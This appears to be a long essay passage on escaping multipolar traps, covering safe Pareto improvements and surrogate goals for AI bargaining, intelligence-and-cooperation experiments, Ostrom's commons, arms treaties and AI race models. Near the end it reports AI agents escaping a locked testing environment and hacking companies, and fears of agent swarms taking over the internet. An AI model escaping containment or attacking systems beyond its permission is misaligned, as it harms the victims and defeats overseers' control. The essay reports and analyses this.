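Updatelessness doesn't settle a real conflict of interest. An updateless agent ignores information that would weaken its bargaining position, including the other side's demand. Two such agents are therefore playing Chicken without seeing each other's move. With the payoffs used earlier (1 each if both swerve, 0.5 for the one who swerves and 1.5 for the other if only one does, and 0 if neither does), a driver should go straight if the other is more than 50 percent likely to swerve. If both drivers start out 60 percent confident that the other will swerve, both go straight and crash. To avoid this, they would need to start with compatible beliefs about each other.

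### Making disagreement less harmful

Oesterheld and the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer instead try to reduce the harm when demands clash, without changing the demands themselves. Their approach uses safe Pareto improvements, which are changes in how agents bargain that leave every party at least as well off as before, however they would otherwise have bargained.

In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) imagine two countries, Aliceland and Bobbesia, that both want an oil-rich desert. Each parliament asks a commission of experts to decide whether to demand the desert. By default, a country backs its demand with an army, so the countries go to war if both demand the desert. The parliaments could instead tell their commissions to send only a political leader, and to treat conflicting unarmed demands as if they were as bad as war.

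| Who demands the desert | Payoffs with armies | Payoffs the commissions pursue under the new instructions | What the countries actually get |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | −3, −3 | −3, −3 | 1, 1 |
| Aliceland only | 2, 0 | 2, 0 | 2, 0 |
| Bobbesia only | 0, 2 | 0, 2 | 0, 2 |
| Neither | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

The commissions face the same game as before with different labels, so they should play it the same way. If both would have sent armies, both now demand the desert unarmed, and each country gets 1 instead of −3. Neither commission has a reason to be bolder, because its own payoffs haven't changed. Suppose instead that each would have demanded the desert a quarter of the time. War would have broken out one time in sixteen, and the new instructions raise each country's average payoff from 0.75 to 1. The parliaments don't need to know these probabilities, or agree on them, to see that the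 change is an improvement.

This argument assumes that the commissions never choose an option that is worse than another whatever the other side does, and that they play two games the same way if the games differ only in their labels. The instructions must also be binding and visible, and each country's instructions must apply only if the other country gives the same ones. Otherwise, one country could send an army against an unarmed neighbour.

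AIs might use the same idea in other ways. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Oesterheld proposed surrogate goals in 2016. An AI could design a successor that cares slightly more about a harmless new goal, such as keeping a particular lamp lit, than about the AI's real goals. An extortionist would then threaten the lamp. The successor would be as willing to give in as the original AI, but if it refused and the extortionist followed through, only the lamp would go out. Two AIs that failed to agree could also simulate a war and honour the result.

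Not every game has room for such an improvement, but outsiders can sometimes make room for one. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, consider a version of Chicken in which the drivers' payoffs add up to 6 unless both go straight, when each gets −9. The drivers first sell a contract that pays its holder 24 if both choose "straight", and then write their moves on paper instead of making them. If both write "straight", they choose a safe outcome worth 6 in total and pay the 24. Apart from the sale money, each still ends up with −9, so neither becomes more reckless. A buyer who thinks there is a 1 in 36 chance of both writing "straight" should pay up to about 0.67 for the contract, which the drivers split and keep whatever happens. The scheme assumes that the drivers have made no other commitments before the sale, since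 they could otherwise raise the price by making it more likely that both write "straight".

Sauerberg and Oesterheld also tested several methods on 50,000 random two-player games of each size, from three to nine moves per player. Letting the players pay each other made safe Pareto improvements considerably more common and more valuable. But it tended to make choosing among them harder, because payments let one player gain at the other's expense.

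### Would rivals adopt them?

A safe Pareto improvement makes everyone better off if everyone adopts it, but some parties may still not want to. In the April 2026 agenda, DiGiovanni sets out what could go wrong. Parties may demand more because they know failure will be less harmful. Those that refuse to take part may also bargain harder against those that do. And the parties may insist on different improvements, which brings back the original dispute in a milder form.

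In earlier work, DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé found conditions under which agents avoid all these problems and each prefer the same improvement, which leaves nobody worse off than if they had fully conceded to the other side. In the fairness example, A would get at least 5 and B at least 6.7, even though their demands conflict.

These results assume that the agents commit independently and that each can verify how the other's commitment would have responded to different commitments. They also assume that an agent doesn't expect rivals that opt out to bargain harder against it for taking part. This last assumption is reasonable if the agent offers the safer fallback only to rivals that don't bargain harder, because those that did would lose the offer. But DiGiovanni notes that the argument may fail if rivals base their demands on something cruder, such as whether an agent uses safe Pareto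 improvements at all.

It is also unclear what an agent must promise before others will join. It could promise to demand the same amount whether or not the other side takes part. But an AI that demands 60 percent in both cases might have demanded only 50 if it had known in advance that the other side would refuse. Some researchers think the promise should rule this out too. An AI might then have to adopt a surrogate goal before making any other bargaining commitments.

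DiGiovanni expects advanced AIs to use safe Pareto improvements by default, but he worries that people or early AIs will rule them out by accident. For example, a developer might forbid an AI from changing its values without human approval as a precaution. If a war between AIs then killed everyone who could give approval, the AI could never adopt a surrogate goal. DiGiovanni suggests an exception for surrogate goals when the AI can't consult anyone.

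## Do smarter people and better institutions escape such traps?

We can't yet observe how superintelligent AIs bargain, but we can study people, who also differ in intelligence. Researchers have had people play the Prisoner's Dilemma since the 1950s, and if intelligence helps agents escape multipolar traps, smarter people should do better in these games. Human institutions also provide evidence, since some communities have shared a pasture for centuries while others have caught nearly all the fish in a sea.

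### Sorting players by intelligence

Jones (2008), in *Are smarter groups more cooperative?*, pooled repeated Prisoner's Dilemma experiments run at many universities between 1959 and 2003. Students cooperated 5 to 8 percent more often for every extra 100 points in their university's average score on the SAT, an American admissions test. This is only a comparison of universities, though, and selective ones differ from the rest in wealth and much else.

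Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos (2016), in *Intelligence, Personality and Gains from Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, tested the link more directly. Students at the University of Warwick took an intelligence test that involved completing visual patterns. Two days later, those who had scored above the median played in one session and those below it in another, without knowing how the researchers had divided them. They usually played for 45 minutes, starting a new repeated game with a new partner whenever the last one ended. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, mutual cooperation earned each player 48 points and mutual defection 25, while a lone defector got 50 and the partner 12. The study had 792 participants across this and several other games.

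| Game | Chance of another round | Higher-scoring and lower-scoring groups compared |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 75% | Cooperation reached 80 to 90 percent in the higher groups and stayed at about 40 percent in the lower |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 50% | Low in both, except in one higher-scoring session |
| A game much like Chicken | 75% | The higher groups compromised more often |
| Stag Hunt | 75% | No significant difference; both soon hunted stag |
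| Battle of the Sexes | 75% | No significant difference in how often they coordinated |

In the Battle of the Sexes, two players get nothing unless they settle on one of two outcomes, and each prefers a different one. Here the favoured player got 48 and the other 25, so taking turns was the fair solution. The higher-scoring groups took turns more often, but the lower-scoring ones avoided the zero payoffs just as well.

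The smarter students were not simply more inclined to cooperate, since both groups cooperated about equally often in their first few games and gave similar answers when asked whether cooperating felt right. By the condition for repeated cooperation given earlier, grim trigger is stable with these payoffs if the chance of another round is at least (50 − 48)/(50 − 25) = 8 percent. Both versions of the game easily met this condition, including the one with a 50 percent chance, so the students could have sustained cooperation in either.

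The shorter game made trusting a stranger riskier. Suppose a student must choose between grim trigger and always defecting, and some partners reciprocate while the rest always defect. With a 75 percent chance of another round, grim trigger earns more on average if at least about 16 percent of partners reciprocate. With a 50 percent chance, the threshold is 38 percent. Intelligence helped students reach the better equilibrium in the longer game, where trust was less risky, but did little for them in the shorter one.

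Much of the difference came from mistakes. After a round in which both players had cooperated, lower-scoring students were more likely to defect, although this was unprofitable against every strategy the students were using. Proto and colleagues compare this to a known lapse in which people can state a rule but fail to apply it. The two groups made similar numbers of mistakes in the Stag Hunt, where abandoning the stag brings an immediate loss and so isn't tempting. Higher-scoring students were also at least as quick to punish a partner's defection, which taught their partners that defecting was unprofitable.

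The researchers grouped other students by personality. Those who scored high on agreeableness, a trait that includes altruism and trust, at first cooperated about 10 percentage points more often than the rest, but this difference mostly disappeared with experience. A cooperative disposition therefore had a less lasting effect in these games than cooperative skill. Conscientious students cooperated less, apparently because they were more cautious.

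### Mixed company

Smart people rarely deal only with each other. In *Intelligence, Errors and Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos (2022) had 214 participants in Heidelberg play a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma in groups that were either separated by intelligence score or mixed. During roughly the first half of a session, the high-scoring groups cooperated about 10 percentage points more often than the mixed groups, and the low-scoring groups cooperated about 22 points less often than the mixed groups. Later the mixed groups caught up with the high-scoring ones, while the low-scoring groups stayed behind.

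Mixing higher- and lower-scoring players raised cooperation and earnings overall, but the gains went to the lower-scoring players, and the higher-scoring ones earned less than they did among themselves. The higher-scoring players also became harsher, returning to cooperation less readily after a partner had defected. The researchers explain this harshness with a model in which forgiving strategies earn less when partners make more mistakes, so good players shift towards grim trigger or even permanent defection. Even an agent that never makes mistakes may therefore have reasons to be unforgiving if its partners make them.

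*Intelligence and strategy choice in indefinitely repeated prisoner's dilemma games* (2025) reports a close replication that reproduced all the main findings of the original study. The replication was large enough to have a 99 percent chance of detecting effects of the original size. Intelligence did not predict cooperation in the first round, but smarter players were more likely to cooperate conditionally and made fewer errors in carrying out their strategies.

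In these experiments, players knew nothing about their partners' abilities. In *Intelligence Disclosure and Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, Lambrecht, Proto and colleagues (2023) showed some players their own test score and their partner's approximate score. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, which 100 of their 430 participants played, this lowered first-round cooperation by around 15 percentage points during the first half of the session. Players who knew they had the higher score cooperated less often in the first round, and the wider the gap, the less they cooperated. In the Battle of the Sexes, these players insisted more often on the outcome they preferred. Pairs coordinated less often as a result, so the higher scorers got their preferred outcome no more often and their partners got theirs less often. When the researchers made the two outcomes more unequal, revealing the scores no longer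 significantly disrupted coordination.

### Where smarter players cooperate less

In a single anonymous round, players have no reason for patience, and the effect of intelligence seems to reverse. Kanazawa and Fontaine's *Intelligent People Defect More in a One-Shot Prisoner's Dilemma Game* cites a survey of experiments that found roughly half of players cooperate in such games. In their own experiment, more intelligent players defected more. They suggest that the human brain evolved among people who met repeatedly, so it has trouble treating an encounter as truly anonymous and final, and that intelligence helps people notice when it is. Whether or not this evolutionary explanation is right, the dominance argument predicts the behaviour, and the finding weakens the hope that clever players would reason their way to Hofstadter's superrationality.

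Results for groups are mixed. In *Intelligence and the Dynamics of Free Riding in Public Good Experiments*, Mekvabishvili had people play a public goods game for 20 rounds. When everyone had the same amount to give, smarter players gave less and expected less from others. When some players were richer, this pattern disappeared. *Leadership under the shadow of the future* (2023) studied a public goods game without a fixed end, in which a leader gives first and the others follow. Smarter leaders were less likely to free-ride, and in simulations based on the players' strategies, groups gave more as their members' intelligence rose. The lack of a fixed end may explain part of the difference, but the two games also differ in other ways.

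Outside the laboratory, Elinder and Erixson (2025), in *An inquiry into the relationship between intelligence and prosocial behavior*, examined records on 1.2 million Swedes. More intelligent people were more likely to give to charity, vote and own an eco-friendly car. The association also held within pairs of twins, so differences between families can't fully explain it. Each of these acts takes some of a person's money or time and has almost no effect on the overall outcome, much like running one filter on Alexander's lake. But the study compares individuals, so it doesn't show that a smarter society would solve its collective problems. In Uppsala University's *Intelligence Linked to Behaviors That Benefit Society* (2025), Erixson argues that getting everyone else to act this way will take economic incentives and cheaper, easier alternatives.

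### People who cooperate if others do

These findings bear on the common objection that Alexander's farmers are more selfish than real people. In a 2001 experiment that Kanazawa and Fontaine cite, half of the participants were conditional cooperators, who give more when others give more, and only 30 percent were free riders whatever the others did. People who prefer to cooperate as long as others do face a Stag Hunt rather than a Prisoner's Dilemma, so everyone cooperating is stable, and they only need enough confidence in each other to start. Models that assume pure self-interest therefore predict too many traps.

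Nintil applies this thought to Alexander's country of electric shocks. Somebody tells their family over dinner that the rule is absurd. The relatives are supposed to kill the speaker, but they don't, because they love the speaker and hate the rule too. Each of them then talks to a few trusted friends, and the rule gradually loses its force. The blog also points to companies that stopped competing with each other. PayPal and its rival X.com merged in 2000 when both feared a crash, and makers of cathode ray tubes formed a cartel to shrink production in an orderly way as demand declined, though this may have been worse for their customers. These are real escapes, but they began with parties who trusted each other or were few enough to meet in one room.

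Conditional cooperation is fragile in larger groups. Suppose that in the earlier four-player public goods game, three players each give the average of what the others gave in the previous round, while the fourth never gives anything. If these three each start by giving all 10 of their units, their contributions fall to 6.7 units each in the second round, 4.4 in the third and only 1.3 by the sixth, though none of the three wanted this. If 30 percent of people are free riders, only about 24 percent of randomly chosen groups of four will have no free riders, and fewer than 3 percent of groups of ten.

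The farmers who gave up their filters after Mike stayed out of the pact fit this pattern. They might have been willing to filter as long as everybody did. The objection refutes the assumption that everyone is selfish, but one person like Mike can still ruin a lake unless the others can deal with him alone, since switching off their own filters punishes everybody.

### A pasture and a fishery

Elinor Ostrom, a political scientist who shared the 2009 Nobel prize in economics, spent decades studying how communities deal with such people. Many economists had assumed that a shared pasture or fishery would be ruined unless a government controlled it or private owners divided it up. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), Ostrom described communities that had sustained shared resources for centuries without either arrangement.

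One is Törbel, a village in the Swiss Alps whose farmers own fields privately but share the high summer meadows. A 1517 regulation forbids anyone to send more cows there than they can feed through the winter. The rule limits each farmer's herd to what their own land can support, and neighbours can check it easily because hay and cows are hard to hide. A village official could fine offenders and keep half the money, which gave him a reason to look for them.

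Ostrom found that the lasting institutions tended to share eight features. They had clear boundaries, so everyone knew who could use the resource, and their rules suited local conditions. Most people affected by the rules could help change them. Monitors answered to the users or were users themselves, and penalties started small and grew with repeated offences. The communities had cheap ways to settle disputes, and outside governments let them organise themselves. Where the resource was large, small organisations worked within bigger ones.

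The gradual penalties contrast with grim trigger. A small fine for a first offence corrects the offender and shows everyone else that somebody is watching, which conditional cooperators need to know. Ostrom chose many of her cases because they had lasted, so the features they share might have been common among the failures too. But she also examined failures, and in 2010 Michael Cox, Gwen Arnold and Sergio Villamayor Tomás reviewed 91 later studies and found that the evidence mostly supported her principles.

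Foreign trawlers helped push the catch of northern cod off Newfoundland above 800,000 tonnes in 1968. In 1977 Canada took control of the waters up to 200 nautical miles from its coast. One government then managed most of the cod, using scientists, quotas and patrols. But the scientists overestimated how many fish were left, partly because trawlers with improving equipment kept finding the remaining shoals. Inshore fishermen complained that their catches were shrinking, but they had little influence over the quotas. Canada closed the fishery in 1992, putting tens of thousands of people out of work, and reopened it commercially only in 2024, on a small scale.

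Nothing suggests that the villagers of Törbel were exceptionally intelligent, but they only had to count cows. The Canadians, who had fisheries scientists, faced a harder problem. Better reasoning about the fish stock might have saved it, if ministers had been willing to act on the answer. Greater technical ability also contributed to the collapse by making the last fish easier to catch.

### Ozone and carbon

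Countries face the same problems with no government above them. In the Montreal Protocol of 1987, they agreed to limit chlorofluorocarbons, ozone-damaging chemicals used in refrigerators and spray cans. Every country eventually joined, and the parties have phased out about 99 percent of the substances the agreement controls.

The incentives to cut CFCs were unusually strong. In *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein cites estimates that complying with the Montreal Protocol would cost the United States about $21 billion and bring it benefits of around $3.6 trillion, mostly from fewer skin cancer deaths. Even if no other country took part, cutting CFCs would still have brought it about $1.4 trillion in benefits. The United States therefore did not face a Prisoner's Dilemma, because cutting was better for it whatever other countries did.

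Other countries had weaker reasons to cut, and the protocol changed their incentives. Members restricted trade in CFCs with countries that stayed outside, so a country that refused to join lost suppliers and customers. A fund paid poorer members' extra costs. The few large companies that made most of the chemicals could sell substitutes instead. Instruments around the world also measure CFCs in the air. In 2018, researchers reported that CFC-11 emissions had been rising for several years. Others later traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions soon fell again.

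Climate agreements have faced much less favorable conditions. Fossil fuels supplied most of the world's energy, so replacing them meant rebuilding entire economies. Sunstein used estimates that the Kyoto Protocol of 1997 would cost the United States $325 billion and bring it $12 billion in benefits. Later estimates of the damage from climate change are generally much higher, but the imbalance helps explain why the United States never ratified the treaty. Canada ratified it, missed its target by a wide margin and withdrew in 2011 without penalty. Under the Paris Agreement of 2015, countries set their own targets and must report on their progress, but face no penalty for falling short. The United States left the agreement for a second time in January 2026.

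The most encouraging change has come from engineering. According to the International Renewable Energy Agency, electricity from new solar farms became about 90 percent cheaper between 2010 and 2023. A country that builds a solar farm because it is the cheapest source of power doesn't need to trust other countries to do the same. This has made the climate problem somewhat more like the ozone problem, even though diplomats are no better at enforcing agreements than before.

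### Battleships and warheads

Arms control is harder still, because a country that keeps its word while a rival cheats may lose a war. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 nevertheless stopped a race in battleships. The United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy agreed to limit the total tonnage of their largest ships. Japan was allowed three-fifths as much as the United States or Britain. It had asked for seven-tenths, but the American negotiators knew it would settle for less because their codebreakers were reading its diplomatic telegrams. The spying weakened Japan's bargaining position, but it also removed private information that might have wrecked the talks.

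The treaty had no inspectors, but battleships take years to build and are hard to hide. Its main weakness was that it put no limit on the number of smaller cruisers, so the navies competed in those until a further treaty in 1930 covered them too. The only penalty for leaving was that others could start building again. Japan, which now wanted equality, announced in 1934 that it would withdraw, and the limits ended two years later.

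Nuclear arms control between the United States and Russia had only two parties and much better monitoring. New START, in force from 2011, limited each country to 1,550 deployed long-range warheads. It allowed up to 18 on-site inspections a year, required regular data exchanges and forbade interference with the other side's satellites. Yet it broke down as relations worsened. Inspections stopped during the pandemic in 2020 and never restarted. In 2023, Russia suspended its participation over American support for Ukraine, though it said it would keep to the limits.

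The treaty expired on 5 February 2026 without a replacement. The previous September, President Putin had offered to observe the limits for another year if the United States did the same. President Trump instead called for a new and better treaty. A few days after the treaty expired, Russia's foreign minister said Russia would stay within the old limits as long as the United States did. This is conditional cooperation without a contract, and it depends on what each side expects the other to do next. Each side also has less information, because the inspections and data exchanges that would reveal a breach had stopped. A new treaty would be harder to negotiate if it had to include China, as the United States wanted, because China's arsenal was much smaller but growing quickly. A limit that froze the current ratio would suit the two larger powers, much as the ratio of 1922 suited Britain and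 the United States.

| Case | Monitoring | Sanctions | Parties | Cheap substitute | Repeated dealings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Törbel's meadows | Easy | Fines | One village | No | For centuries |
| Northern cod | Misleading | Quotas, set too high | One main government, many boats | No | Yes |
| Montreal Protocol | Good | Trade restrictions | Many countries, few producers | Yes | Yes |
| Kyoto and Paris | Fairly good | Almost none | Nearly all countries | At first no, now increasingly | Yes |
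| Washington Naval Treaty | Adequate for battleships | Others could rebuild | Five | No | Until Japan withdrew |
| New START | Good until 2020 | Others could rebuild | Two | No | Until relations broke down |

Six cases are too few to establish which ingredient matters most, especially since they differ in so many other ways. But no ingredient seems to be enough alone. Few parties and good monitoring weren't enough for New START, and Kyoto wasn't secured by the fact that its countries would have to deal with each other indefinitely.

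### Which ingredients can intelligence supply?

The clearest way smarter people help is by inventing cheap substitutes for harmful products. A harmless refrigerant or a better solar panel makes cooperation less of a sacrifice, and highly capable AIs could presumably invent many such things. These inventions would help even if AIs were no better than diplomats at making agreements or trusting each other. They help less where the parties are competing for position, because no invention can satisfy two rivals who each want to be the stronger.

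Intelligence also improves monitoring, as the tracing of CFC-11 shows. But it helps cheats avoid detection too, and which side gains more depends on what is being monitored. Battleships are easy to spot, while a rival's software may be hard to find because it can fit on a few machines. Clever parties can also write better rules, such as Törbel's limit on cows or Montreal's restrictions on trade. They are equally good at finding gaps in the rules, as the naval architects did with cruisers.

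A well-designed sanction still needs someone with the power and the will to impose it. The trade restrictions in the Montreal Protocol worked because its members controlled most of the market. Canada's partners could have designed a penalty for leaving the Kyoto Protocol, but one harsh enough to work might have kept Canada from joining.

Circumstances mostly determine how many parties there are and how likely they are to meet again. Greater foresight can make an agent value a long relationship more, as it apparently did for the Warwick students, but it can't create one with a rival that expects to dominate soon. Japan understood the naval treaty when it left. Dai's mergers would be an exception because they would reduce the number of parties, but the AIs would first have to solve the problems of verification.

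### From people to AIs

In the experiments, smarter people were better at sustaining cooperation in a repeated game when the payoffs and rules were clear and they could expect enough future rounds. This doesn't establish that smarter agents cooperate in general. The experimenter truthfully told participants what everyone would earn, nobody could change the rules or eliminate a partner, and the stakes were a few euros.

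The range of ability was also tiny compared with the gap between people and a superintelligence. Estimated IQs in Heidelberg ran from 76 to 127. If intelligence helps mainly by preventing careless mistakes, the benefit may run out well before superintelligence, once an agent rarely makes them. Extrapolating Jones's increase of 5 to 8 percent per 100 points would soon give cooperation rates above 100 percent.

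A LessWrong post about Jones's findings, *[LINK] Higher intelligence correlates with greater cooperation*, objected that they cover only humans and imply nothing about AIs or aliens without human motives. That goes slightly too far, because any agent that cares about its future payoffs should benefit from keeping a profitable partnership. But the students in both groups arrived with the same habits, including a willingness to open with cooperation when they knew almost nothing about their partners. Intelligence had no detectable effect on how they played the first round, so it helped them build on that willingness but did not produce it. An AI might start with more of this willingness than people have, or with none.

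The institutions depended on human circumstances too. A farmer in Törbel couldn't copy himself, leave his body or become ten times stronger over the winter, and his neighbours knew where he lived. The villages Ostrom studied also had generations to try out rules and correct them after a bad year. Powerful AIs could face their first serious trap with no such history, and an error as large as the one that collapsed the northern cod fishery might leave nobody able to repair the damage.

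## What do arms-race models and the AI race itself show?

The companies and governments that build AI may already be in a multipolar trap. Several company leaders have said publicly that they want the whole industry to slow down, but their companies keep racing. Researchers have also modeled such races mathematically, assuming that the competitors never miscalculate.

### Arming for defence

Two countries can end up in an arms race even if neither wants to attack. Each buys weapons to feel safer, which makes the other feel less safe and buy more. The political scientist John Herz named this the security dilemma in 1950. Robert Jervis later argued that it is worst when attacking is easier than defending and nobody can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones.

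AI is often hard to classify as offensive or defensive. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that a model built by Anthropic taught itself to find and exploit security flaws that had gone undetected for nearly two decades. A government could use such a model to repair its own software or to break into a rival's, and the rival can't tell which the government intends.

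*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) defines a country's security as its own AI capability minus *ψ* times its rival's. Suppose a country's capability grows by 10 if it races and by 6 if it takes care, and *ψ* is 1.5. Each country gets −3 if both take care and −5 if both race. If only one races, it gets 1 and the other gets −9. These payoffs make this a Prisoner's Dilemma.

But the result depends on *ψ* being above 1. If *ψ* is 0.5, both countries get 5 by racing and 3 by taking care, so neither would want a slowdown. The formula leaves out the danger that the AI itself goes wrong, and that danger could turn the race back into a trap.

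### Racing to the precipice

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) focuses on that danger. In its model, *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

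A team's payoff is 1 if it builds a working AI, 1 − *e* if another team does, and 0 if there is a disaster, where *e* is the enmity between teams. So teams don't care who wins when *e* is 0, and a rival's success is as bad as a disaster when *e* is 1. When *μ* is high, teams differ more in capability and cutting corners makes up less of the gap, so skill matters more than risk-taking.

Suppose first that nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. If all teams choose the same *s*, each wins with probability 1/*n*. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount *ε* raises its chance of winning by *ε*/*μ*, and winning is worth *se* more to it than letting another team win. But the cut also adds *ε* to the risk of disaster in the 1/*n* of cases where it would have won anyway. The gain and the loss balance when

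*s* = *μ*/(*en*),

or the teams choose complete safety if this comes to more than 1. With two teams, *e* = 1 and *μ* = 1, each chooses a safety level of 0.5, and half of all races end in disaster. With five teams, 80 percent do.

Armstrong and colleagues also solve the model for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. When *μ* is 2, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

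| | Nobody's capability known | Each team knows its own | Everyone's capability known |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Two teams, enmity 0.5** | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| **Two teams, enmity 1** | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| **Five teams, enmity 0.5** | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| **Five teams, enmity 1** | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Less enmity always reduces the risk. More teams usually increase it, but they can lower it when skill matters a lot and each team knows only its own capability. Only weak teams gamble then, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more teams. If *μ* is 4 and enmity is 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 4.7 to 4.0 percent.

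### The cost of knowing more

Surprisingly, information makes the race more dangerous. When every team's capability is known, the leading team will win, but it must cut safety enough to deter the second team from trying to overtake it. Suppose enmity is 0.5 and the leader is ahead by 0.3. If the leader chooses a safety level of 0.6, the second team would have to drop to 0.3 to catch up, and its expected payoff would be 0.3. Letting the leader win is also worth 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3, so the second team gains nothing by competing. In general, the leader's safety level is its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1.

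Close races are therefore very dangerous, and the leader knows when it is in one. Large leads don't fully offset this danger, because a leader can't be more than completely safe. A team that knows only its own capability takes more risk when it is weak. With two teams and enmity of 1, it chooses a safety level of half its capability, up to a maximum of 1. In the model, risk is always lowest when teams don't know any team's capability, including their own, but it can be lower when they know everyone's capability than when they know only their own. With two teams and *μ* and *e* both at 0.5, the risk is 50 percent when teams know no capabilities, 67 percent when they know all of them and 78 percent when each team knows only its own.

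This is a problem for the idea that smarter parties would do better. The teams in the model already reason perfectly. Greater intelligence would presumably help real teams find out how close their rivals are, which would move them towards the right of the table.

The result can be reconciled with the earlier argument that private information causes wars and that disclosure could prevent them, because Fearon's states can sign a deal once they know each other's strength. The teams in this model can't make agreements, so information only reveals which of them have to take risks. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that agreements could move teams away from the dangerous equilibrium, and warn that secrecy makes it harder to build the trust that agreements need.

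### Races in which restraint survives

Recent models reach more hopeful conclusions by changing what the competitors can do. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) describes work by Fudenberg and Koh in which two firms share the risk of a disaster and choose how fast to advance. They may race forever if the risk is low, but not if it is high. A slower pace is harder to sustain when capabilities are hidden, which is nearly the opposite of what Armstrong and colleagues found.

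The main reason is timing. In Armstrong's model, teams choose their level of safety once. According to *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), Fudenberg and Koh's firms watch each other's progress and respond to it, so a firm can hold back as long as its rival does. Like grim trigger, this works only if each firm can see what the other is doing. For realism, *Cooperating against Catastrophe* assumes in its own model that rivals see a firm's new capabilities only after the firm releases them.

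*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) argues that self-interest could lead two countries to a moratorium. In the main version of its model, a country that races accepts a 15 percent risk of disaster. Winning safely is worth 1 and losing safely is worth 1 − *W*, where *W* is the winner's advantage over the loser.

In a simplified version, the countries are equally capable, a country that races alone is certain to win, and only the winner's AI can cause a disaster. If both pause, each can expect 1 − *W*/2, while a country that breaks the moratorium gets 0.85, so the moratorium is stable if *W* is at most 0.3. Racing is still the best response to a rival that races, so the countries are in a Stag Hunt, and each will pause only if it is confident enough that the other will. If *W* is above 0.3, they are in a Prisoner's Dilemma.

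*W* plays the same role as enmity, but at an enmity of 0.2, Armstrong's teams would still face about a 10 percent chance of disaster if there are two teams, *μ* = 2 and everyone's capability is known. Those teams can reduce their safety slightly, whereas a country in the simplified moratorium must accept either the full 15 percent or nothing. A moratorium is harder to sustain if each side can break it slightly.

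A moratorium is also harder to sustain if one side is behind. Suppose the leader would win 73 percent of the time if both paused. In the simplified version, the leader would respect the moratorium for any *W* up to about 0.56, but the other country would do so only up to about 0.21. Similarly, *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) found, in an experiment with people, that players who fell behind were more inclined to develop unsafely. However, this analysis was exploratory, and the risk fell only on the player who took it.

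### Companies that describe their own trap

In June 2026, according to Axios, Anthropic became the first leading AI company to call explicitly for a globally coordinated way to pause. The legal publication Lawfare quotes the company's offer to slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same. This is conditional cooperation, but there is no agreed way to check whether others are meeting the condition.

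In July, OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped a locked testing environment and hacked into at least two companies, including the AI platform Hugging Face. A week later, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown in case one became necessary (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). The signatories said competitive pressure kept any company from slowing down alone. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the statement.

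OpenAI unilaterally delayed one model, Astra. It announced the delay in August, citing cybersecurity concerns, but released the model in early September. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quotes OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, as saying that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer.

On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower AI development in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He wrote that AI was increasingly helping to build its successors, and he feared that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of agents like those that attacked Hugging Face could take over the internet. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside each company with the same access as an employee, that companies in democracies then agree on safety standards and limits on speed,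 and that governments seek a global agreement. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. OpenAI's Sam Altman, SpaceXAI's Elon Musk and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis all voiced support the same day, and Altman promised that OpenAI would also admit evaluators.

Some critics doubt Amodei's motives. *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* (Berkowitz, 2026) quotes the investor Chamath Palihapitiya, who thinks the plan would concentrate power in Anthropic. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. The leader in a race does have more to gain from freezing everyone's position. Still, admitting evaluators is a substantive step, since they could expose a company that breaks its promises.

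By 30 November, Amodei had made a more specific proposal. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he called for a law limiting how fast AI can improve itself, but described stopping or pausing development as "both infeasible and undesirable". He also acknowledged a tension in Anthropic's strategy. The company tries to start a "race to the top", in which rivals copy its safety practices. This works best if Anthropic leads, but staying ahead speeds up the whole field. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) replies that Anthropic pulls others into both the race on safety and the race on capabilities, which does more harm than good if its safety practices are inadequate.

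### Is it legal to slow down together?

Competition law makes it risky for rivals to agree on a slower pace. Amodei asked the US government to mediate between the companies, or at least to issue a "narrow waiver" for certain conversations about safety. Altman answered that the companies didn't need to wait for an exemption before starting work.

Six days after the essay, four people who pay for AI subscriptions sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026), an Associated Press story, reports their claim that the leaders' public exchange was part of an illegal deal to slow development, which would make subscriptions less valuable. The plaintiffs object to companies agreeing among themselves to slow down, but not to a company slowing down by itself or to companies asking Congress for rules. So without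 government action, the only slowdown they accept is one that a company makes alone, which the companies say competition prevents.

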